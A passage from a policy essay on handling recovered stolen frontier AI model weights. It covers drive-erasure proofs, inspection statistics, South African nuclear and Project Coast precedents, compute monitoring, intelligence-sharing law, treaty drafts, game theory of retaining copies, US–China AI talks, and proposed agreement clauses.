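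Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also describe a version in which the device returns only a short code calculated from the data. The calculation requires a key, which is the last part of the data to arrive, so the device must store everything else before it can start. With an ordinary hash, the device could calculate the code as the data arrived and discard the data.

Perito and Tsudik tried this on a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory. Receiving the data took about a minute, and calculating the code took 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the formula. A 10-terabyte drive that writes one gigabyte a second would take 2 hours and 47 minutes to fill and about as long to read. An inspector who tested many drives at once could check hundreds in a few days.

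Inspectors can save time by checking only some blocks, chosen at random after the drive is full. If a fraction *f* of the blocks is missing and the inspector checks *t* of them, the chance of noticing is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*t*</sup>. In Perito and Tsudik's example, 1% of the blocks are missing and the inspector checks 512, which gives a 99.4% chance by this formula, although the paper prints 99.94%. Spot checks work even better for weights, because a model is so large. A 1-terabyte file hidden on a 10-terabyte drive takes up a tenth of the blocks, so checking 100 blocks would reveal it 99.997% of the time. A copy compressed to half that size would be found 99.4% of the time.

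All of this depends on the inspector knowing how much the drive can hold. If a 10-terabyte solid-state drive has another 7% of its cells in reserve, the inspector cannot fill those 700 gigabytes, which are more than enough to hold a compressed copy of the model. A government could also alter a drive to report less space than it has. Perito and Tsudik assume that nobody has changed the hardware, and note that software checks cannot work against someone who has changed it.

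They also assume that the device gets no outside help. A dishonest owner could pass the random data to a second machine, which would store it and answer the inspector's questions while the first machine kept the weights. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) write in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that this trivially defeats most of the earlier methods. They developed three methods and proved them secure even when the device has outside help. These work partly by timing the replies to many quick questions. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a reply that arrives within a microsecond cannot have involved a machine more than 150 metres away. It could still have involved a closer one, so inspectors would have to search the building and unplug the cables.

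*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven erasure methods on three small devices, the largest with 440 kilobytes of memory. All seven were practical, but none was best in every setting. One example shows why results for sensors may not carry over to AI models. In it, the methods that resist outside help guarantee the erasure of 90% of an 8-kilobyte memory, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that cheating succeeds. That is useful for removing a virus from a sensor, but the same guarantee on a 10-terabyte drive could leave 1 terabyte unerased, enough to hold the whole model.

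Gil-Pons and colleagues add that this kind of research does not address whether a forensic laboratory could recover the old data. Drives known to have held the weights should therefore still be ground up. A proof of erasure is suitable for machines that may have held traces of the weights and will be used again, provided inspectors have examined the hardware.

### Copies the inspector has never seen

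A drive that passes the test is empty, but the result is no evidence about whether another copy exists. The drive would also have passed if its owner had copied the weights to another drive that morning.

Inspectors can test only the devices that somebody has declared or found, so testing more devices can't prove that no copies remain. Proving that would require searching every place where a copy could be, including the memory cards in people's wallets.

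Certified deletion, a technique from quantum cryptography, seems to offer a way to check that no copies remain. Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam published a version in 2020. The sender encrypts a message and stores some of the information needed to read it in particles such as photons. The recipient can measure the particles in one way to keep that information, or in another way that destroys it and produces a certificate. The recipient cannot do both, and cannot copy the particles first because quantum mechanics makes it impossible to copy an unknown quantum state. A valid certificate therefore shows that the recipient can no longer read the message, even if the key leaks later.

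Certified deletion does not help with recovered weights, which are already an ordinary file. Encoding one copy in photons would not affect the others. It could help only if a developer had sent the weights in quantum form to someone who never decrypted them, because decrypting them produces an ordinary file.

### How much a clean inspection proves

An inspection that finds nothing should still lower suspicion somewhat. Suppose other governments think there is a 30% chance that a state kept a copy, and that an inspection would find an existing copy 20% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, 300 states would have kept a copy, and inspectors would find 60 of these copies and miss 240. They would also find nothing in the other 700 states. Of the 940 clean reports, 240 would be wrong, so a clean report should reduce suspicion from 30% to about 26%.

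| Chance that an inspection finds an existing copy | Suspicion after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 95% | 2% |

To bring the suspicion of a remaining copy below 5%, an inspection would need about an 88% chance of finding it. Nobody has measured this chance for hidden weights, and even 20% may be too high if the copy is on an unplugged drive in a safe.

Ten clean inspections, each with a 20% chance of finding a hidden copy, would reduce the suspicion that one remains to about 4%, but only if the inspections were independent. Inspectors who return to the same buildings are partly repeating the same test. If the copy is in a building they may not enter, all ten inspections will miss it.

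Searching computers for weights is also awkward for both sides. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who took part in inspections in Iraq, South Africa and Libya, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that a French-led team of UN nuclear inspectors copied the entire hard drives of trading companies in Baghdad in 2002 and 2003 and took the copies away to study. Inspectors looking for weights should not use this method, because a successful search would create another copy of the model. They could instead search on site for files whose hashes match those of the weights, but this would miss a copy that somebody had encrypted or altered.

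The state being searched has its own reason to refuse, because inspectors who can look through a security service's storage for a large encrypted file can learn much else. Kelley reports that UNSCOM, the first UN commission on Iraq's weapons, let some of its missile inspectors plant sensing devices unrelated to their task. This ruined UNSCOM's reputation, and the UN replaced the commission.

The destruction of every copy also becomes less likely as more governments hold them. If five governments each have a 95% chance of destroying their copies, and their decisions are independent, there is about a 77% chance that all five will do so. With ten governments, the chance falls to about 60%. For a 95% chance that all five destroy their copies, each would need about a 99% chance of doing so.

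Whether the governments decide independently matters less than one might expect. As long as each government's own chance of complying is 95%, the chance that all five comply is between 75% and 95%, however closely their decisions are linked. It is 75% if no two governments ever cheat at the same time, and 95% if they all cheat together or not at all. The danger is that cheating by one government, or a rumour of it, makes the others less than 95% likely to comply.

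Inspecting all five governments would help only a little. If each inspection had a 20% chance of finding a retained copy and all five came back clean, the chance that nobody had kept one would rise from 77% to 81%. Giving copies to two governments instead of five would raise it to 90% without any inspections.

### South Africa's uranium and its papers

South Africa is the best-documented case of inspectors checking whether a state's declaration was complete after the state had destroyed its records. The country secretly built six nuclear bombs and parts of a seventh, then dismantled them before it accepted full inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in September 1991. It did not tell the inspectors that the bombs had existed. The IAEA had to check whether South Africa had declared all its nuclear material.

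The inspectors could do this because uranium, unlike information, cannot be copied. An enrichment plant separates uranium into a part with more of the isotope uranium-235 and a part with less, but it cannot create the isotope. If 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium containing about 7 kilograms of uranium-235 go in, the product, the waste and the losses must together contain about 7 kilograms of the isotope. A shortfall means that someone measured badly or that material is missing.

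South Africa's plants had kept operating records back to the mid-1970s, although the inspection rules required only five years. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how the team compared these records with transfers between plants and with electricity use, for which it had figures from 1980. Enrichment takes a lot of electricity, so secret production would have increased a plant's use. The first calculation showed an apparent shortfall. The plant's managers had never measured the waste carefully because it was worth so little. The team later resolved most of the discrepancy using more records.

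The inspectors also had to consider whether the records were forged. South Africa would not let the records leave the country but allowed samples to be taken. Former inspectors recall in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by the American national laboratory PNNL, that laboratories in several countries dated the ink and paper and all reached the same result. One inspector who reconstructed 15 years of operations with a hand calculator said he came to recognise the habits of individual record-keepers, which he thought nobody could fake.

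In September 1992 the IAEA reported finding "no evidence" that South Africa's declared inventory was incomplete. Six months later President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built and dismantled nuclear weapons. The IAEA's conclusion about the uranium was still correct, because South Africa had melted down the bombs and declared the metal. But the report had not mentioned a weapons programme. The inspectors had even visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert where South Africa had dug two shafts for nuclear tests in the 1970s. They reported no evidence that anyone had tested a device there.

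The inspectors may have suspected more than they wrote. Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, later said that South Africa had made more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed, so the agency would have had to raise the matter if de Klerk had not. Still, the inspectors were answering a narrow question when they reported "no evidence" of missing uranium. Governments that receive a similar statement about weights should ask which places the inspectors visited and what they looked for.

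By 23 March 1993, the day before the announcement, South Africa had destroyed most of its classified weapon documents, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). Inspectors compared surviving handwritten lists of dismantled parts with the log books kept when the bombs were built, and checked the numbers stamped on the remaining components. Nobody had listed the parts taken from the first device, which South Africa had built for a demonstration, or recorded how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into experiments.

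The team recommended keeping the remaining archive for three months, in case of further questions, and then destroying it. Perricos recalled filling trucks with papers and burning them in the desert. South African officials said they had allowed no copies, for their own security. "You can't guarantee there are no records," Perricos said. Inspectors could audit the uranium to see whether any was missing, but they had to take the officials' word about the documents.

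South Africa was also unusually helpful. It promised access to any place connected with the programme and considered requests to visit other places case by case. Kelley lists two agreed exceptions, for the military systems that would have delivered the bombs and for foreign suppliers. Exempting suppliers would leave a serious gap in a search for stolen weights, because whoever supplied the file may well have kept a copy.

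Even with this cooperation, the IAEA took until 2010 to formally conclude that all of South Africa's nuclear material was accounted for. By then it had lost the files on its day-to-day work there. Kelley writes that the files went missing in the late 1990s and that the agency shredded some of them when they turned up in 2008. He also argues that South Africa should not have destroyed its weapons before the inspectors arrived, because the inspectors then had to rely on circumstantial evidence.

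Weights are more like the papers than the uranium. Copying a terabyte takes about as much electricity as boiling a cup of water, and it leaves no shortfall for an audit to find. Network capacity can sometimes limit how much data could have left a machine over the network, as it can for the seized server, but it doesn't limit how much someone could have copied to a drive connected by hand.

The nearest equivalent of South Africa's plant records would be the copy register and the access logs of every machine that held the weights. These records contain no part of the model, so governments can keep them for decades after destroying it. Governments should keep a full set in each of several countries, so that nobody can lose or alter the only one.

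### The trunks of Project Coast

South Africa also had a chemical and biological weapons programme, Project Coast, led by a military doctor, Wouter Basson. International inspectors verified the dismantling of the nuclear programme, but not of this one. Officials had moved Project Coast's technical data onto computer disks, and the paper records were supposed to be gone.

In January 1997 police arrested Basson in a drugs case and seized four trunks of Project Coast documents. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses under apartheid, was already looking into the programme. Its researchers had been relying on press clippings, a few intelligence reports and material that one man had gathered in Europe.

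The trunks were found about four years after the programme ended, and only because of an arrest. A government can therefore sincerely report that it has destroyed everything while individuals still have papers. An official might keep a copy to sell, or as protection against being blamed later.

The 95% in the calculation about five governments has to account for what individuals do as well as what officials decide. Suppose that 20 technicians in one government could have copied the weights, and that there is a 1% chance that each of them did. If they act independently, the chance that none did is only 82%. Limiting how many people can access the file is more effective than asking them to sign a statement afterwards.

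### Watching for the model in use

A hidden copy does little harm until someone runs it, so governments could watch for its use instead of searching for the copy. Proposals for AI agreements emphasize monitoring large computing sites, mainly to catch secret training, but running a stolen model takes far less equipment than training one.

Eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, can hold a 1-terabyte model with some room to spare. They fit in one server that draws about 10 kilowatts, as much as four or five electric kettles. A model that uses all of its trillion parameters for each token needs about 2 trillion operations per token, or two per parameter. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the server could produce at most about 1,600 tokens a second, or nearly 140 million a day. Real systems are often slower, but many models run faster because they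 use only some of their parameters for each token.

Training takes far more computation. The 2025 US rule on exporting weights applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Reaching that threshold would take about 32,000 chips running for 90 days at the same speed per chip.

| | Running one copy | Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8 | About 32,000 |
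| Power for the servers | About 10 kilowatts | About 40 megawatts |
| Space | One server | A large data centre |
| Time | As needed | About 90 days |

A site that draws 40 megawatts needs a large grid connection and cooling equipment visible in satellite images, but a single server fits in an office building with a good air conditioner. A few dozen hackers working for a government could share one server, while a company that sold millions of customers access to a stolen model would need many more.

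The proposed monitoring schemes would mostly fail to detect someone running a retained copy. The scheme that Baker and colleagues describe covers the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months and deliberately excludes smaller activities. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements by controlling hardware, considers specialised AI chips but leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. An ordinary server with a terabyte of memory and no AI chips can run a large model, though slowly.

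Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of groups of, for example, 128 chips. This would stop the groups from training a large model together but deliberately leave enough capacity for questions and answers, so any such group could still run a stolen model.

Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring every running copy of a model would be difficult because inspectors would have to know about all of them. They consider it promising to keep the weights inside one secure data centre and watch that building closely. This is good advice for a developer, but it comes too late for weights that have already been stolen. They also expect that a determined state could disguise what its chips are doing from instruments that measure signals such as power use.

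Chips that record what they run would be more useful. Baker and colleagues describe security features that could log traces of a chip's activity for confidential analysis. Inspectors could then look for the stolen model in the logs of any monitored chip. But Baker and colleagues say this still poses unsolved technical problems and that states might have to replace older, insecure chips. A state would need to keep only eight of the older chips to hide one server.

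### Recognising the model's answers

Outsiders can also recognise a stolen model by its answers if they can query it. If someone offers the model to the public under another name, the developer can ask it prepared test questions for a few dollars. The developer cannot do this if a government uses the model only inside its own buildings.

The developer may still see text or code that the model produced, such as a program left behind after a cyberattack, but it is hard to tell whether this came from a stolen copy because the developer's own customers get similar output every day. Some developers add a hidden statistical pattern to their models' choice of words so that software can recognise the text later. The program that selects each word usually adds this pattern, so a thief can avoid it by running the weights with a different program.

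The developer's records of customer sessions may help more. If code clearly comes from the developer's model but appears in no customer's session, somebody may be running another copy. This check works only if the developer has kept its records for long enough, and many customers insist on quick deletion. The attacker may also have edited the code, or produced it with a model distilled from the original.

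A stolen model is easier to recognize if the developer never released that version. No customer could have received answers from it, so a close match with a suspect model's answers would point to the theft. A developer whose unreleased version is stolen should therefore save a large sample of that version's answers before deleting its own copy.

### Insiders and intelligence

People are the most promising source of evidence, because they can reveal a copy that is switched off. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence among their six ways of checking compliance. None of these needs new technology, but it is unclear how well they work. For whistleblower programmes, that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

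Those numbers favour someone hiding a single copy. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each person who knows about it has a 2% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others.

| People who know | Chance that someone reports it within a year |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% |

A secret training project might involve hundreds of people, but one person can keep a copy of the weights and a handful can run it. The people most likely to know about a hidden copy are those who handled the weights legitimately, and the copy register should list them. Inspectors can interview them separately and compare their accounts, as the IAEA interviewed the main staff of South Africa's weapons programme.

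Intelligence services can find copies that inspectors are not allowed to look for, but they miss things and sometimes raise false alarms. Kelley writes that Western agencies knew a lot about Libya's dealings with the Khan network, yet the nuclear weapon drawings surprised all of them. The United States claimed that aluminium tubes imported by Iraq were for uranium centrifuges, but the importing company's records showed that their specifications matched the casing of an Italian rocket.

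A report that a state has kept a copy is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the copy exists. If the source names a building or an official, inspectors have a much better chance of finding the copy than they would in a general search. They will still not be able to rule out other copies, just as they could not in Libya, where Kelley calls the question of further copies "impossible to answer".

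### How long a missing copy matters

The search for copies matters somewhat less each month, because a thief gets no updates from the developer and the stolen model soon falls behind. Someone who stole the version of Mythos that Britain's AI Security Institute evaluated in April 2026 would have been at least two versions behind by September. If progress continued at that speed, a government that kept a copy to gain a lead over its rivals would lose most of that lead within a year or two.

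A model keeps its capabilities, though, even after newer models surpass it. A copy of that version of Mythos would do about as well against the institute's simulated network ten years later. The holder can also improve it with further training or connect it to better tools.

An old copy stays dangerous for longer when its targets change slowly. Companies fix flaws in their software, and newer models help them find more, so an old model's knowledge of particular flaws goes out of date. Its general skill at finding new ones stays useful for longer, and hospitals and water companies often run old software for years. Biological knowledge goes out of date even more slowly. Software updates can't protect people from a pathogen that a model has helped someone make more dangerous, although vaccines and better disease surveillance could reduce the harm.

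The loss of a lead therefore matters most to governments competing with each other, and much less to the victims of an attack. A missing copy would become unimportant if equally capable models were freely available, because an attacker could download one instead of using the stolen copy. The danger would be at least as great, but finding the missing copy would no longer reduce it.

Governments could stop looking for copies of a stolen model once the best open-weight models match it on the dangerous tasks, such as attacking networks or answering questions about pathogens. The developer could check this once a year by testing the original against those models. In the invented case, the two possible copies that left the server should stay on the register as unconfirmed until the open models do as well on all of these tasks, even if the developer stopped selling the stolen version years earlier.

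## Writing the agreement

Keeping two missing copies on a register for years works only if governments have promised to maintain the register and report what they find. No published agreement appears to contain such a promise for recovered weights. The closest precedents are agreements on classified information, intelligence and nuclear weapons.

### Agreements on protecting classified information

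The United States has general security of information agreements with dozens of countries, and many other pairs of states have similar ones. These agreements set rules for handling secrets but don't require either country to share any. A recipient usually promises to guard the secrets about as well as the sender does, use them only for the stated purpose and report any loss. It often also promises to respect private rights such as patents and trade secrets.

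These agreements protect information that one government has classified and given to another. They would not cover weights that police find on a criminal's server unless the finding state classified the file and passed a copy to an ally. The finding state would then count as the originator of a model that a foreign company built, and it could forbid the ally from telling that company. The promise to respect trade secrets would help the developer only a little, because the developer is not a party to the agreement and cannot enforce it.

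Governments can also end these agreements quickly. The one that Japan and South Korea signed in 2016 runs for a year at a time, and either side can end it with 90 days' notice. South Korea gave notice in August 2019, during a dispute over trade and wartime forced labour, and suspended the notice that November, hours before the agreement would have lapsed. Such agreements normally require both sides to keep protecting what they have already received. An agreement on weights would need the same rule, because a government could still hold a copy after relations with the other government worsen.

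### British and American intelligence sharing

The UKUSA agreement of 1946 required Britain and the United States to exchange nearly everything they learned from foreign communications, including captured code documents and equipment. Either side could make an exception only with the other's agreement.

Whether the 1946 agreement would cover weights depends on how an agency obtained them. The text deals with the communications of foreign governments and people acting for them. If a British or American signals agency copied the weights while a foreign intelligence service was sending them between machines, the file would arguably be intercepted traffic, and the agency would owe its partner a copy. If police found the same file on a rented server, the agreement would not apply. The current rules may differ, because much of what the two countries have agreed since 1946 is still secret.

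An automatic duty to share is a poor rule for weights because it creates a second full copy before anyone has decided whether the partner needs one. The two governments could instead agree that the duty covers reports about a recovered model but not the model itself.

The 1946 text also requires each side to get the other's consent before giving intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially. An AI developer is a business, so an agency might need its partner's consent to warn the company that someone has stolen its model.

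### Sharing nuclear weapon information

American law lets the government share nuclear weapon information with allies in two tiers. Under a 1964 agreement, NATO members can receive the information they need to plan their defence, train their forces, assess an enemy's weapons and build compatible delivery systems. An ally can receive help with weapon design only if it has already made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons. Congress added this condition in 1958 with Britain in mind, and the United States and Britain signed their Mutual Defence Agreement that year.

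The tiers resemble the levels of access proposed for a recovered model, in which most governments receive findings and very few see the model itself. But the agreements cover only nuclear information, so they would not apply to an ordinary frontier model. They might apply if a weapons laboratory had retrained the model on secret design data before it was stolen. American law treats such data as secret from the moment it is created, even by a private company, and a court could decide that the retrained weights contain it.

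No comparable law makes ordinary weights secret from the start. Congress could pass one, but it would bind only people under American jurisdiction. A foreign government that found the weights would still have made no promise about them.

### Proposals for AI agreements

Researchers have drafted treaties on AI, mainly to limit the training of new models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Two years later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) produced a much more detailed draft. MIRI is an American group that wants to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe to do so.

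*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Members would have to put any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared building, where inspectors could monitor it. An international technical body would coordinate the work.

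None of the draft's fifteen articles covers stolen or recovered weights, and its limits would barely affect someone who held a copy. The 16-chip limit applies to both computing capacity and memory, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight H200 chips could run the model in the invented case and would escape monitoring, because it has 1,128 gigabytes of memory and about half the permitted computing capacity.

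The holder could also secretly retrain the model a little. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so 10<sup>22</sup> operations would train a trillion-parameter model on about 1.7 billion tokens. Researchers have weakened models' safeguards with far less text.

The draft covers handing over weights that a state has trained itself. If a training run needs approval, the state must give the technical body copies of the model on request, including the finished version. Inspectors at the site may not take away any data or storage devices. Under Article XIII, states get no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees.

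Article X could undermine this protection because it requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. The article lists reports, registers and inspection results as examples but does not mention weights, so Scher and colleagues probably did not mean to include them. A government that wanted a rival's model could still argue that weights are information. An agreement on recovered weights should therefore state explicitly that a duty to share information does not cover the weights.

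The draft's rules on destruction cover only chips. A broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction, which would be a good rule for copies of weights too. The inspection rules would work less well for weights. A state must open a suspected site within 24 hours, which is long enough to wipe a drive many times. The United States and China must also both approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory.

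Two papers on checking compliance treat theft mainly as something to prevent. Scher and Thiergart list securing weights against theft among the measures governments need to start on early. Their paper's three goals are locating AI chips, ruling out large training runs and confirming that test results are genuine. None of these concerns an already stolen copy, though the methods for confirming test results could help governments check that examiners tested the model listed on the register.

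Baker and colleagues want inspection methods that reveal no secrets, partly so that inspections do not leak models. They also suggest that governments could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, or define it as a violation. This would be valuable in an agreement on weights, because a refusal to answer questions is much easier to detect than a hidden drive.

### The temptation to keep a copy

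Suppose two states each have a copy of the weights and promise to delete it, but either can secretly break the promise. A state that keeps its copy for the first year gains 2 points, and the other state loses 3 points through lost advantage and a greater risk of theft. All figures in this example are invented. State A's result comes first in each cell.

| | State B deletes | State B keeps |
|---|---|---|
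| **State A deletes** | 0, 0 | −3, +2 |
| **State A keeps** | +2, −3 | −1, −1 |

The two states face a prisoner's dilemma. State A does 2 points better by keeping its copy, whatever State B does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if State B deletes its copy, and −1 instead of −3 if State B keeps it. State B faces the same choice, so both keep their copies and get −1 each, although each would have gotten 0 if both had deleted them.

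The chance of discovery can deter a state from keeping a copy. If *v* is what the copy is worth in a given year, *p* is the chance that someone discovers it that year, and *L* is what the cheat would lose if discovered, the cheat gains from keeping the copy that year only if *v* is greater than *p* × *L*. Detection therefore deters cheating only if it leads to a penalty. If the two states never expected to deal with each other again, *L* would be close to zero, and even certain discovery would not deter them.

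The penalty for keeping a copy is mostly the loss of future cooperation. Governments will seldom recover stolen frontier weights, so a threat to keep the next model they recover is weak. A threat to stop sharing intelligence or end a trade deal is stronger. Suppose an ally caught with a copy would lose 3 points a year for ten years, or 30 in total, while a rival would lose half a point a year, or 5 in total. If the chance of discovery is 10% a year, the expected loss from keeping the copy for another year is 3 points for the ally and 0.5 for the rival.

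The copy also loses value as newer models appear. The table assumes that its value halves each year.

| Year | Value of the copy that year | Ally's better choice | Rival's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Delete | Keep |
| 2 | 1 | Delete | Keep |
| 3 | 0.5 | Delete | Either |
| 4 | 0.25 | Delete | Delete |

The rival eventually prefers to delete its copy, but only after getting at least three-quarters of the value the copy would ever provide. A later deadline would therefore make the promise to delete it easier to keep but less valuable.

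### Allies

The result for allies depends on whether the threat to end the intelligence partnership is believable. Ending it would hurt both sides, so a government that caught an ally with a hidden copy might complain in private and carry on as before. If the ally expects to lose 15 points instead of 30 if caught, its expected loss is 1.5 points a year, and it will keep the copy for the first year.

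The developer can make a more believable threat because it loses little by cutting off a government's access to its current model. If that access is worth 15 points to a government that cheats, the total penalty returns to 30 and deleting is again the better choice. This is another reason for the developer to offer the finding state that access in return for destroying the recovered model.

### Rivals

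To deter the rival from keeping a copy in the first year, the chance of discovery would have to be above 40%. Inspectors have no known way to achieve that for a well-hidden drive. Rivals should therefore avoid giving each other full copies, since neither could rely on the other's promise to delete one.

Inspections can do more if a state wants a copy only as insurance. Baker and colleagues point out that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a disadvantage. Suppose such a state loses half a point a year by guarding a copy, and the copy saves it 2 points if the other side has kept one and nothing if it hasn't. The state should delete its copy if it thinks there is less than a 25% chance that the other side is cheating.

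If a government starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that its rival has hidden a copy, an inspection that finds nothing would lower that estimate below 25% if the inspectors had a 50% chance of finding a hidden copy, but not if they had only a 20% chance. Better inspections can therefore help rivals that fear each other, but they do much less to restrain a rival that simply wants the model.

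### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to talk about AI risks and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 September that Washington had proposed a way for the countries to notify each other of national security incidents, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls were not on the agenda for the AI talks.

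China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of these trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Trump and President Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington on 25 September. The White House then announced the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) in Khaleej Times.

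No published description says that the channel covers stolen weights. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text defined an "incident" and gave "a stolen model?" as his first example. He also asked who would be at each end of the line.

The three experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* described incidents that a stolen model on a seized server would not yet have caused. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson divided incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks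 using AI.

Triolo added that both governments would first need rules requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents, and then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. For stolen weights, they would also need rules for the police and intelligence services, which are more likely than a company to find a copy.

The channel was still unfinished in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a speech in which Bessent said the United States had begun "establishing a new dialogue" with China. He described the channel as a way to give prompt warning of serious incidents, and he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging those practices would not require either country to show the other its weights.

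Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. The next meeting was expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

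Chan told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A narrow use of the channel seems more realistic. If Chinese police found a stolen American model that someone was using to attack hospitals, Beijing could warn Washington about the attacks and send the file's hash. It would have less reason to report a copy that nobody was using, because the warning would reveal that China had the weights and lead to a demand for their return. The United States would have the same incentives if it found a Chinese model.

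### Clauses for the invented case

The clauses below are a proposal for the three non-rival governments in the invented case. The developer cannot sign a treaty, but it could sign a separate contract accepting the parts that affect it.

| Clause | Promise | Can the others check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Within 36 hours of identifying a stolen model, the finding state gives its hash to the home state and one named executive at the developer. An ally that supplied a tip can delay this by up to 14 days if it gives reasons. | **No**, if the finding state says nothing |
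| Holder | The police keep all the drives in one named building, under seals that an inspector from a third country has applied. | **Yes**, from the day of sealing, but not for copies made earlier |
| Copy register | The police record every copy and tell all parties of any change within a day. Each party keeps the register in its own country. | **Partly**: inspectors can check each entry but not whether the list is complete |
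| Access | Named examiners run only the agreed tests, on one offline machine, with observers present. No government receives its own copy. | **Yes**, while the observers are there |
| Use of findings | The parties use the results only for defence and prosecution. They do not train models on the answers or give the developer's secrets to its competitors. | **Mostly no** |
| Deadline | The police destroy the working copy by a fixed date and all other copies within 30 days of the last appeal. Extending either date requires everyone's consent. | **Yes**, for listed copies |
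| Witnesses to destruction | The developer and the home state watch the police grind up each drive and sign a certificate with its serial number. Until they sign, the copy counts as existing. | **Yes**, for listed copies |
| If a copy surfaces | Whoever finds it seals it and reports its hash within 36 hours. Any party can question another about it and must receive an answer within five days. | **Partly**: the hash can identify the file but seldom shows who leaked it |

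The notice clause is useful only if the governments sign it before a seizure. They could add it to an existing agreement on classified information, along with a definition that covers recovered weights even if no one has classified them. They can negotiate the other clauses after the drives are sealed.

The 36-hour and five-day limits come from the MIRI draft, which uses them for acknowledging and answering a complaint. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an answer. A shorter limit suits weights because someone can send a copy abroad in hours, although an honest government may need longer to search its own offices. Such a government could give a first answer within five days and a full one within, say, 60.

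The promise about findings is the hardest to check. A government could secretly distill the model, and tests for copied weights would not detect this. The access clause should cap the number of questions, and observers should keep the full record of answers in the vault. Examiners would leave with only a written report. They could still remember a useful attack, but they could not take away enough answers to train a rival model.

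The last clause needs care because two copies may already be missing. If a copy of the model appears for sale a year later, it may have come from one of the thief's transfers rather than from a government, so the parties should not treat its appearance as proof that one of them cheated.

The examiners can mark the working copy with small changes to its weights so that the parties can recognise it if it leaks. The police must leave the server file, the forensic image and the backup unaltered as evidence, so the examiners cannot mark those.

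The agreement should also let a government surrender an unlisted copy without penalty during the first year. Officials may find one in an archive, as the Swiss prosecutor did, and would have a reason to hide it if they feared punishment. After that year, a government that kept an unlisted copy or refused to answer questions would lose its access to the developer's current model. The home state would have to promise not to restore that access on its own.

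All of these duties should continue if a government leaves the agreement. Otherwise a government that wanted to keep its copy could give notice and wait for its duties to end.
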